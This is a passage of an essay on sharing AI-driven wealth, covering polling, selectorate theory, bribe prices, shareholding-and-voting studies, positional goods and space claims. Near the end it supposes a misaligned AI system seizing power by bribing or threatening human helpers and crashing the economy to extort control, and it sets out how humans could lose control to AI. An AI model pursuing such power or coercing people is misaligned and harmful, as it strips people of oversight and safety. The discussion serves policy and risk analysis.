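Many Americans want the gains shared. Diamant (2026), in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*, reports that nearly seven in ten people in the June survey supported Sanders's 50% transfer. Support was still 64% when the polling firm, Verasight, told people that he was behind it, so it does not seem to depend on leaving out a divisive name.

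Verasight asked people what they favoured, not what they expected to happen. Someone who supports the transfer but thinks Congress will never pass it has as much reason to scramble for position as someone who opposes it. High support might raise expectations a little, since politicians want to win elections, but Alaskans elected a governor who promised a full dividend and still didn't get one.

No published poll seems to have asked the same people whether they want a share of the gains and whether they expect to get one. Pollsters could ask, for example, how likely people think they are to personally receive at least $10,000 a year from AI companies' profits by 2035. They could then ask again after describing a presidential promise, a trust, or shares already in the person's name. The change in the answers would show how much each arrangement affects people's belief that they will be paid.

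The most important people to ask whether the gains will be shared would be engineers and students who say they are already in a hurry. The general public may be the wrong people to ask, because somebody who thinks their own job is safe has little reason to join a race for position, whatever they believe about sharing. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center report in which 62% of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected one on their own job. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving subject.

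## Would a stake in AI stop people from backing whoever controls it?

Someone who fully expects a share of AI's gains may still want favours from whoever controls it. People back a likely winner when it rewards only its supporters, so a share that everyone gets by right should make those favours matter less. But the share also gives people a reason to want AI companies to make money. It could therefore stop them from backing one company against another but lead them to back all the companies against the government.

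### What supporters get and other people don't

Political scientists use selectorate theory to explain how leaders keep their supporters. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group of supporters the leader needs to stay in power. The selectorate in a democracy is the electorate, while in a one-party state it may be the party's members, and the winning coalition may be a few powerful officials.

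A leader can spend money on public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards, such as contracts and bribes, which go only to people the leader chooses. Suppose $1,000 could buy a public good worth $20 to each person. A leader who needs 10 supporters can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. A leader who needs 100 supporters can give them only $10 each, so they will prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when the leader needs 50.

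Private rewards also make supporters afraid to defect. A rival can promise them more, but once he has power he will choose the supporters he likes best. If the winning coalition has W members and the selectorate has S, each person has only a W / S chance of a lasting place. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, build this into a condition for loyalty. In a simplified version that treats every dollar alike, and in which people value next year's money at 95% of this year's, a supporter who defects gives up future rewards worth

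19 × (1 − W / S) × yearly private reward

If a leader pays $100,000 a year to each of 10 supporters in a selectorate of 1,000, defecting costs a supporter about $1.88 million. If the leader instead needs 500 supporters and divides the same $1 million among them, each gets $2,000 a year and defecting costs $19,000.

Public goods do not appear in the formula because the supporter would also get them from the rival. A guaranteed share of AI profits would be left out for the same reason. The share would reduce the dollar cost of defecting only if it used up money the leader would otherwise spend on favours.

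The W / S chance should also worry people who back a laboratory early because they expect it to look after them. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees before AGI and needs only 50 afterwards. If each employee is equally likely to be among the 50, an informal promise of $10 million is worth $100,000 on average. Employees who own shares have a better claim because it doesn't depend on anyone's favour. This extends the theory to companies, which Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors did not study.

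### The price of loyalty

A guaranteed share could still make supporters more expensive to buy, because a bonus matters less to someone who is already secure. Suppose someone with $10,000 would need a $100,000 bonus to help a company hide a safety problem. The bonus would leave them with 11 times as much money. With logarithmic utility, as in the earlier examples, they would want the same 11-fold increase however much they started with. If a guaranteed $50,000 raised their starting amount to $60,000, the company would have to offer $600,000.

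The result depends on whether the controller can cancel the share:

| | What the person has after refusing | Bonus needed to win them over | Supporters the controller can buy with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No share | $10,000 | $100,000 | 10,000 |
| $50,000 share that the controller can't touch | $60,000 | $600,000 | About 1,670 |
| $50,000 share that the controller can cancel | $10,000 | $50,000 | 20,000 |

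If the controller can take the share away from anyone who refuses to back it, the share becomes part of the bribe, and loyalty costs the controller half as much as it would if people had no share. The controller would only have to add a condition to the scheme, not abolish it. Gardels's plan for citizens' accounts already requires people to vote regularly. That condition is harmless, but a later government could choose a worse one.

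The stakes now under discussion would raise the price much less. For the person with $10,000, a 5% stake in six leading AI companies, worth $2,260 a person at December's prices, would raise it from $100,000 to about $123,000. Sanders's fund would raise it to about $304,000. An engineer who already has $1 million and wants the same 11-fold increase would cost $10 million without the fund and $10.2 million with it. So even a large public stake would do little to make laboratory insiders speak up about a danger. It would do more for the contractors, clerks and guards whose help a controller might also need. (The calculation leaves out conscience, which stops some people at any price.)

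Selectorate theory gives less reason to expect that a controller would keep the scheme. A leader who needs only a few supporters does better by paying them than by paying everyone, and AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that when governments that rely on oil, minerals or foreign aid face a possible revolution, they tend to cut public goods, including the freedoms that help people organise, and are more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments without such income tend to provide more public goods and become more democratic. AI profits might resemble oil money because they would need little work from citizens, though that comparison is an inference.

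Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also point out that Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote doesn't consider an elite that buys off only some of the poor. An AI company or president could likewise win over the most troublesome tenth of the population with a bonus and give the rest nothing. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) finds that leaders provide fewer benefits the longer they rule, and that a growing share of those benefits goes to private rewards. This effect is smaller than that of the size of the winning coalition, but a permanent controller would rule for a very long time.

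### A public that wants AI companies to win

Politicians and companies have been fairly open about hoping that a stake will make AI more popular. In June 2026, Trump said of letting Americans share in the success of AI companies that "by doing that, they're gonna like it better", according to Axios' *Trump*. The same article reports that some industry leaders also expect wider ownership to improve AI's image. There is nothing wrong with wanting people to benefit from AI and like it, but a stake becomes a problem if it leads them to stop supporting rules that would protect them.

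Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), an investors' newsletter, predicts that a dividend would create a "political constituency for AI profitability itself", because households defend a cheque they are used to receiving. The newsletter regards this constituency as an underrated advantage, since it is written for people who own the other 95% of the shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, instead warns that a fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

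Suppose a safety rule delays a powerful model, which cuts the value of AI companies by 10% but spares each person a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Each American would lose about $226 with the 5% stake in six companies and about $2,040 with Sanders's fund. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so avoiding the risk is worth at least $1,000 a person. At $1,000, someone who weighs only these two sums would accept the delay with the smaller stake and oppose it with the larger one. A stake big enough to make people hard to bribe could therefore also make them oppose safety rules.

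A worker on the median wage of $63,000 would gain far more from keeping their job for another year than they would lose on either stake. But once AI has taken that job, the dividend may be most of what they live on. Public support for restraint could therefore weaken after AGI, when AI systems would be most capable of causing harm.

This depends partly on what the fund owns. People who hold only AI shares gain when AI companies grow but bear only part of the damage an accident does to everyone else. A fund that also owned hospitals, farms, banks and insurers would bear more of that damage, so its owners would have more reason to want AI companies to be careful.

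### When the government owns what it regulates

A government that owns shares in a company loses money if it sets strict safety rules for that company. Universal Asset Owners add that the government would have influence even if its shares carried no votes, because such a shareholder "still has the regulator's phone". They summarise a Bloomberg Opinion article arguing that the government would also have a reason to keep out competitors to the established AI companies.

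But the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes profits. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, a free 5% stake would raise its claim on a company's profits to only about 25%, while Sanders's 50% levy would raise it to about 60%. By this measure, the levy would add far more to the conflict than the 5% stake, which would add little.

Shares do differ from taxes in other ways. A stake in six companies gives the government a reason to prefer those six, whereas a corporate tax also applies to new companies, so the government gains whichever company succeeds. Share prices also react within minutes, so a regulator who blocked a model could see that day how much the decision had cost the public. Axios lists two alternatives that others have suggested: taking a percentage of AI companies' pre-tax income, or taxing tokens, the small units of text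 that AI models process. A token tax would still give the government a reason to want people to use more AI, but not to favour a particular company.

Wilkins and Tucker defend public ownership as a way for citizens to influence the companies. They think the debate is really about whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a handful of companies change work and public discussion. They don't defend how the Trump administration acquired its stakes, with little public debate. They note that public bodies own all or part of companies such as Volkswagen and Renault, and think such stakes have helped keep jobs at home.

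Their argument depends on who votes the shares. Sanders's commission would hold half the votes and could block a dangerous plan. A 5% stake could block very little, and even less at Alphabet and Meta, where special classes of shares give some holders extra votes. The gifts that companies have discussed would therefore give the public a stake in the profits but hardly any say in how the companies make them.

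Votes don't guarantee good oversight either. The German state of Lower Saxony controls a fifth of Volkswagen's votes, and its politicians sat on the company's supervisory board while Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests. They evidently failed to stop the cheating, which American regulators made public in 2015. This doesn't prove that the stake made German officials lenient, since Lower Saxony wasn't responsible for testing the cars.

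### What happened when people became shareholders

Even small holdings can change how people vote. Before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (*Valuing Peace*, 2019) randomly assigned 1,036 Jewish Israeli voters to receive financial assets worth $50 or $100 and 309 others to receive nothing. Most of the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares, and some people got vouchers to buy into an index fund. Participants could trade a tenth of their holding each week for up to seven weeks, and they lost that tenth in any week they made no decision. Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys, and hardly anyone guessed the connection.

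Among people assigned assets, 30.9% voted for left-wing parties, which in Israel mainly means parties that favour peace talks with the Palestinians, compared with 24.8% of the group without assets. For right-wing parties, the figures were 31.2% and 35.8%. The study included extra centrist voters, who change parties more easily. After adjusting for that, Jha and Shayo estimate that the assets raised the left's vote by about 4 percentage points and lowered the right's by about 5.

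A third of the people assigned assets had to cash out just before the election, and their votes shifted at least as much as those of the other asset holders, so people were not simply voting to raise the value of their own shares. Being given $50 of assets also had almost as much effect as being given $100. Jha and Shayo think that following the market made people more aware of what the conflict was costing Israel's economy. A year later, voting intentions still differed between people who had been assigned assets and those who had not.

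A similar thing happened in Finland when people became shareholders without getting any richer. In the late 1990s, three customer-owned telephone companies became listed companies, and their customers' certificates turned into shares. About 120,000 people who had owned no listed shares now did. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) compared elections in these areas with elections in the rest of the country, including places with similar earlier voting trends. The published version puts the rise in the right-of-centre vote at 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

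Self-interest again seems too weak to explain the shift. Kaustia and colleagues calculate that the conversion made a one-point cut in the tax rate worth only about 60 cents more a year to a new shareholder. They suggest that owning shares led people to look at political questions as investors do. Because the companies chose to convert, this is weaker evidence than a random experiment, but it is much better than a plain comparison of shareholders with everyone else, since political views also affect who invests. Kaustia and Torstila (2011), in *Stock market aversion?*, find that moderate left-wing voters are 17–20% less likely to own shares than moderate right-wing voters.

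Owning shares may even make people less supportive of redistribution. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo gave members of a national sample in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks. In an earlier draft, Margalit and Shayo (2017) report that investing in shares moved people to the right on fairness, redistribution and how far success depends on luck. They also became more favourable to privatising national insurance, the system that pays for Britain's state pensions. In Israel, views on economic policy barely changed overall, but people put slightly more responsibility on the poor themselves. A government that gave citizens shares to build support for a fairer economy might instead increase support for lower taxes.

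People may need to keep their shares for any of this to last. Earle and Gehlbach (2002), in *A Spoonful of Sugar*, studied a 1996 survey of 1,459 Czechs, some of whom had received shares in the voucher programme. Those who still held shares were more supportive of the country's market reforms, while taking part in the programme made little difference by itself. Czechs who had regained property the communist state took from their families strongly favoured reform. The survey cannot show whether the shares changed anyone's mind, because people who already liked markets may have been more likely to keep them. If the shares did have an effect, a ban on selling AI shares would protect people's insurance and keep them on the companies' side for longer.

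None of these studies gave people shares in AI companies or asked about AI safety, so applying them to AI is an inference. But $50 was enough to change votes, while a stake has to be large to make someone financially independent of a patron. The small stakes that AI companies are offering could therefore win the companies political support long before giving anyone economic security.

The Israeli participants also had to think about their shares every week, whereas most people would ignore a locked account or a national fund. It is also unclear which way owning AI shares would shift people's views. The Israelis became more willing to make concessions to avoid a costly conflict, and AI shareholders might decide that a disaster would cost them more than a safety rule. But a share price reflects the cost of a new rule at once, and it can't reflect the cost of a disaster that the rule prevented.

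### If the controller is an AI system

The controller could also be a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might still need people to maintain data centres, open bank accounts or keep quiet about what it was doing, and it might offer to pay them.

A stake in AI would give citizens a reason to help prevent an AI system from seizing power. Shares have value only while courts enforce ownership and companies pay dividends. An AI system that had seized power could ignore the courts, so shareholders would have reason to expect it to stop paying. It is well established that shares depend on the law, but the claims that an AI system would stop paying and that people would resist it for that reason are inferences.

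Jha and Shayo cite earlier work by Jha that connects shareholding with support for Parliament's supremacy during the seventeenth-century English Revolution. Investors who side with the law against a king might also side with it against an AI system. The parallel is loose, though, because the king needed taxes and soldiers from his subjects, and an AI system might not need either from people.

A would-be ruler could also offer far more than any dividend. An AI system that expected to control the world economy could promise $1 billion to each of 10,000 helpers for less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. But the offer is weak because the system may not need any of them after it wins. In selectorate terms, W would then be zero, and so would each helper's chance of a lasting place. The system might keep its word while it was still recruiting others, but a sensible helper would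 want to be paid in advance.

That makes a guaranteed share most useful while the AI system has little money. With $10 million, it could pay 100 helpers at the earlier price of $100,000 but only 16 at $600,000. Once it could earn or steal billions, the difference would hardly matter. A share also wouldn't stop people who don't know whom they are helping, such as a technician who thinks the instructions come from an ordinary customer.

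A ruler has to pay for a bribe when it succeeds, but a threat uses resources only when it fails and the ruler has to carry it out. An AI system that could credibly threaten everybody might therefore make people comply using almost no resources. Owning a share can even make a threat more effective. If the AI system could reduce someone to their last $1,000, a person with $60,000 would have more to lose than a person with $10,000. With logarithmic utility, the loss of well-being would be about 78% larger. So a guaranteed share makes people harder to bribe but, if the AI system can reach their assets, easier to frighten. The share makes almost no difference when the threat is to someone's life.

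Carvalho retells a television story that combines both methods. A superintelligent yogurt offers to solve America's problems in exchange for a lease on Ohio, and threatens to give its knowledge to China if the government refuses. It later supplies a plan to pay off the national debt, but the government doesn't follow the plan exactly and the economy collapses. The yogurt then offers a rescue in return for supreme executive power. Carvalho reads the yogurt as a human elite with new forms of power and does not discuss what shareholders would do. But if an AI system could crash the economy and then offer to restore it, people who lived on dividends would be under the most pressure to accept.

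## What would people still compete for if the gains were shared?

If everyone had a share in AI that paid a good income and that no company or government could take away, people would have much less reason to fear poverty. But some would still want to live in the best part of town or decide how their country uses AI, and raising everyone's income would not let more of them do so.

### Goods that depend on rank

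The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). An economy can produce more cars per hour of work, but it can't produce more top jobs or more quiet streets near the centre of a city. Hirsch compared the competition for them to a crowd standing on tiptoe. One person who does it sees better, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better than before. He expected people to spend more of their income on positional goods as they grew richer. If he was right, AGI could intensify this competition by making almost everything else cheap.

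Robert Frank, another economist, thinks people care about rank more for some goods than for others. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he offers a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He says most people take the smaller house, but wouldn't take a more dangerous job just because other people's jobs were more dangerous still. So people may give up safety or free time, which they value for its own sake, to move up a ranking that everyone else is also trying to climb.

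In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway put similar choices to 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. One choice was between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income. Another was between two weeks of holiday while others got one and four weeks while others got eight. Only about one in five chose the shorter holiday.

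The choices were hypothetical, so nobody actually gave up $50,000 for higher rank, and half the sample preferred the higher income. But someone who would halve their income to stay ahead of the neighbours is unlikely to stop caring about rank just because everyone's income has doubled.

### Why equal payments leave the order alone

Here are three people before and after two kinds of sharing. In the first, each gets $1 million from an outside source. In the second, they pool half of their combined wealth and divide it equally.

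| | Before | $1 million each from outside | Half of all wealth divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $10,000 | $1.01 million | $1.84 million |
| Middle | $1 million | $2 million | $2.34 million |
| Richest | $10 million | $11 million | $6.84 million |
| Richest compared with poorest | 1,000 times | 10.9 times | 3.7 times |

The ratios shrink enormously, but the order stays the same, as it would at any level of sharing below 100%. At 100%, all three would tie.

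The smaller ratio weakens the richest person's advantage in some kinds of competition but not in others. If all three people want the only house on a lake and will spend everything they have, the richest gets it in every column. They have to pay just more than the middle person can, so the price rises from about $1 million to $2 million with the outside payment or $2.34 million with the shared pot, and the increase goes to whoever already owned the house. If the three instead spend everything on the raffle-like contest for political influence described earlier, the richest person's chance of winning falls from 91% to 79% with the outside payment and to 62% with the shared pot.

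### What stays scarce

Robots could build a fine home for everyone, but they couldn't put all of those homes on the same lake. Even if a government taxed the value of the lakefront land and divided the money, only a few families would have the view.

Influence is harder to share, because it means getting one's way when others disagree. Even if citizens have equal votes, a country adopts only one policy on any question, and people will compete to shape it. They will also compete for a say over how AI is used, because a handful of people can write the instructions that a laboratory's systems follow even when millions own shares in it.

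People could still compete for outer space. Although it is vast, the useful places close to Earth are limited, and the first to arrive could keep others out. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that grabbing unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

The law on this is unsettled. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate anything in space or claim sovereignty there, as Steer explains in *Why current space race could turn fatal*. The Artemis Accords, an American framework, introduced "safety zones" around lunar activities, which could include mining. Steer sees the zones as an attempt to "carve out a loophole", according to Hindustan Times' *Artemis II* (2026). On election night in November, Trump proclaimed the right of Americans to develop and settle the solar system under American law, but added no money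 or programmes, according to *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026).

Companies are already claiming room in orbit. *The Orbital Enclosure*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that American regulators have licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites by 2040. Under Musk's gift, each American child would get a tiny claim on the profits from those satellites and almost no say over who else may use the orbits.

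### Alexander's moon

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who he thinks are worrying about the wrong thing. He jokes that even if a few oligarchs end up owning everything, his readers will at worst get a terraformed moon in a galaxy owned by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to people less fortunate.

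He put the argument more plainly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If AI does not transform the economy, people will still have jobs. If it does, the economy might grow 100-fold, as it did after the Industrial Revolution, or a million-fold if people settle the solar system. After 100-fold growth, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. People with no savings would stay as well off as they are now if charities and governments passed on 1% of wealth, or 0.0001% after million-fold growth. He says Americans now redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

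The 1% figure works better for one rich country than for the world. If the American economy grew 100-fold, 1% of it would be about $90,000 a year for each American. If the world economy grew as much, 1% would be about $14,000 a year for each person. Giving everyone in the world the American median wage of $63,000 would take about 4.4%. That is still a small share, so Alexander's main point still holds.

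Readers of Astral Codex Ten mostly doubted that the money would come. They thought Amodei might break his pledge, or somebody less generous might end up with the galaxies. One reader feared that a government could halve the payments to anyone whose opinions it disliked, which would be harder if people legally owned their shares.

Alexander accepts that people who lose their jobs early could have a very bad time before the economy has grown, and he thinks they should have savings ready. A modest guaranteed income in 2029 might therefore matter more to people afraid of poverty than owning a moon in 2060.

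Alexander has less to offer people who want rank. He thinks that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune before AGI would bring little more than pride, though he grants that some people would mind if their neighbour forever owned a moon 20% bigger than theirs. He advises competing for another kind of status. His example is St Veronica, who is famous for lending Jesus a cloth on the way to the crucifixion, while everyone has forgotten the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. (A reader replied that Veronica is probably a legend, and Alexander said she was only a metaphor.) He expects future historians to be so numerous that they could study nearly everyone alive today, which would make fame less scarce than it has ever been.

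This might well appeal to someone who wants admiration, but not to someone who wants power. Alexander agrees that rule by a few AI owners is a serious danger. He thinks people should fight it, and that founding another business-software company would not get them into the ruling group anyway.

### Galaxies for sale

Alexander also helped write AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It was published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that AI would take most office jobs and every citizen would be guaranteed a dividend, which would start at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The 2035 dividend is nearly 1,600 times the yearly payment under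 Sanders's bill.

In the epilogue, everyone gets claims on resources in space and can sell them, so people who were rich before AGI can buy other people's galaxies and keep them permanently. The epilogue treats the lasting inequality as tolerable because even the people at the bottom would be very rich by today's standards. It also reserves a tenth of the resources for people who had behaved altruistically. Alexander says the galaxy auctions were kept out of the main text for fear that policymakers in Washington would find them too strange.

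One critic of the epilogue would count such a future as lucky but still calls its permanent underclass unacceptable and avoidable. Extra rooms in a mansion soon make little difference to the owner, but extra energy might keep mattering if people can use it to keep their minds running. Someone with 1,000 galaxies could then live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The critic also thinks people who expect AGI to lock in whatever they hold will take reckless bets beforehand and resist any safety measure that delays their payoff. The critic thinks a prize for altruists would not change this, because most people would rather accumulate wealth than be good and hope for a reward.

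The critic suggests two remedies, neither of which would take anything from the rich. One is to forbid people to sell their claims, as the law does with organs. A ban would prevent a repeat of Russia's voucher sales, but it would also block trades that both sides wanted. It may also be less necessary than it seems. One participant in a discussion of *AI 2040* doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people. People with $1.6 million a year would also be under less pressure to sell than the Russians were.

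The other remedy is to leave most of space unallocated. Governments could settle who gets everything within 1,000 light-years and decide later about the next 1,000, and so on outwards. The second zone would have seven times the volume of the first, so nearly everything would remain open after the first round. People would want to be at the top as much as before, but they would be in less of a hurry, because losing in 2031 would no longer mean losing forever. But the winners of the first round could use what they had won to win the second. If each person got an equal share, people might also make copies of themselves to collect more shares.

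Somebody would have to enforce these claims across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses using superintelligent surveillance to do it. Whoever wrote the instructions for that surveillance would have more power than anyone who only owned galaxies. A person who wants power could therefore receive $1.6 million a year, feel safe from poverty, and still do almost anything to help write those instructions.

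### If humans lose control

All of this assumes that somebody will keep respecting human property. *On Owning Galaxies* says people believe AI shares will one day buy moons because they lack imagination. *Dos Capital* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property rights against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, sets out how ownership could fail in three steps, starting from the premise that AI can do all work better and more cheaply than people:

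1. Companies replace their workers. A thin layer of shareholders is left between the machines, which do everything, and the state, which enforces property rights.
2. The state takes the shareholders' assets, perhaps during a war. Today a government that did this would damage its economy, because people work and invest less when they expect to be robbed. Obedient machines would carry on as before. Shareholders have no army, and a public that had lost its jobs would hardly rise up to defend billionaires.
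3. The officials lose control in turn. People sleep, and they think slowly. States that leave decisions to AI will beat states that wait for a human to approve them, until the people nominally in charge have nothing left to decide.

Shares would then protect nobody, not even the founders of the laboratories. Great wealth might even be a danger at the second step. Plutarch tells of Quintus Aurelius, a Roman who kept out of politics but found his name on the dictator Sulla's list of people to be killed. Aurelius said he was on it because of his country estate.

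Borretti admits that the second step depends on the disputed claim that the rich have little political power of their own. Laine expects nearly the opposite. If Borretti is right about the rich but wrong about the officials, ordinary citizens might do quite well, since a state that had seized the AI companies and still answered to voters could share the profits with everyone. The third step depends on states competing without restraint, which the treaty in *AI 2040* is supposed to prevent. Even there, humans eventually hand control of nuclear weapons to AI systems they trust, so everyone's property would depend on that trust being justified.

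For someone who accepts all three steps, a fortune and a citizen's share are equally worthless after AGI. Someone less sure should still discount both, which weakens the motive to compete for position even if nothing is shared. A person convinced that humans will lose control might still want money to enjoy in the years that are left, or might join a laboratory to try to make its systems safer. A dividend that begins after AGI would give them no reason to change either plan.
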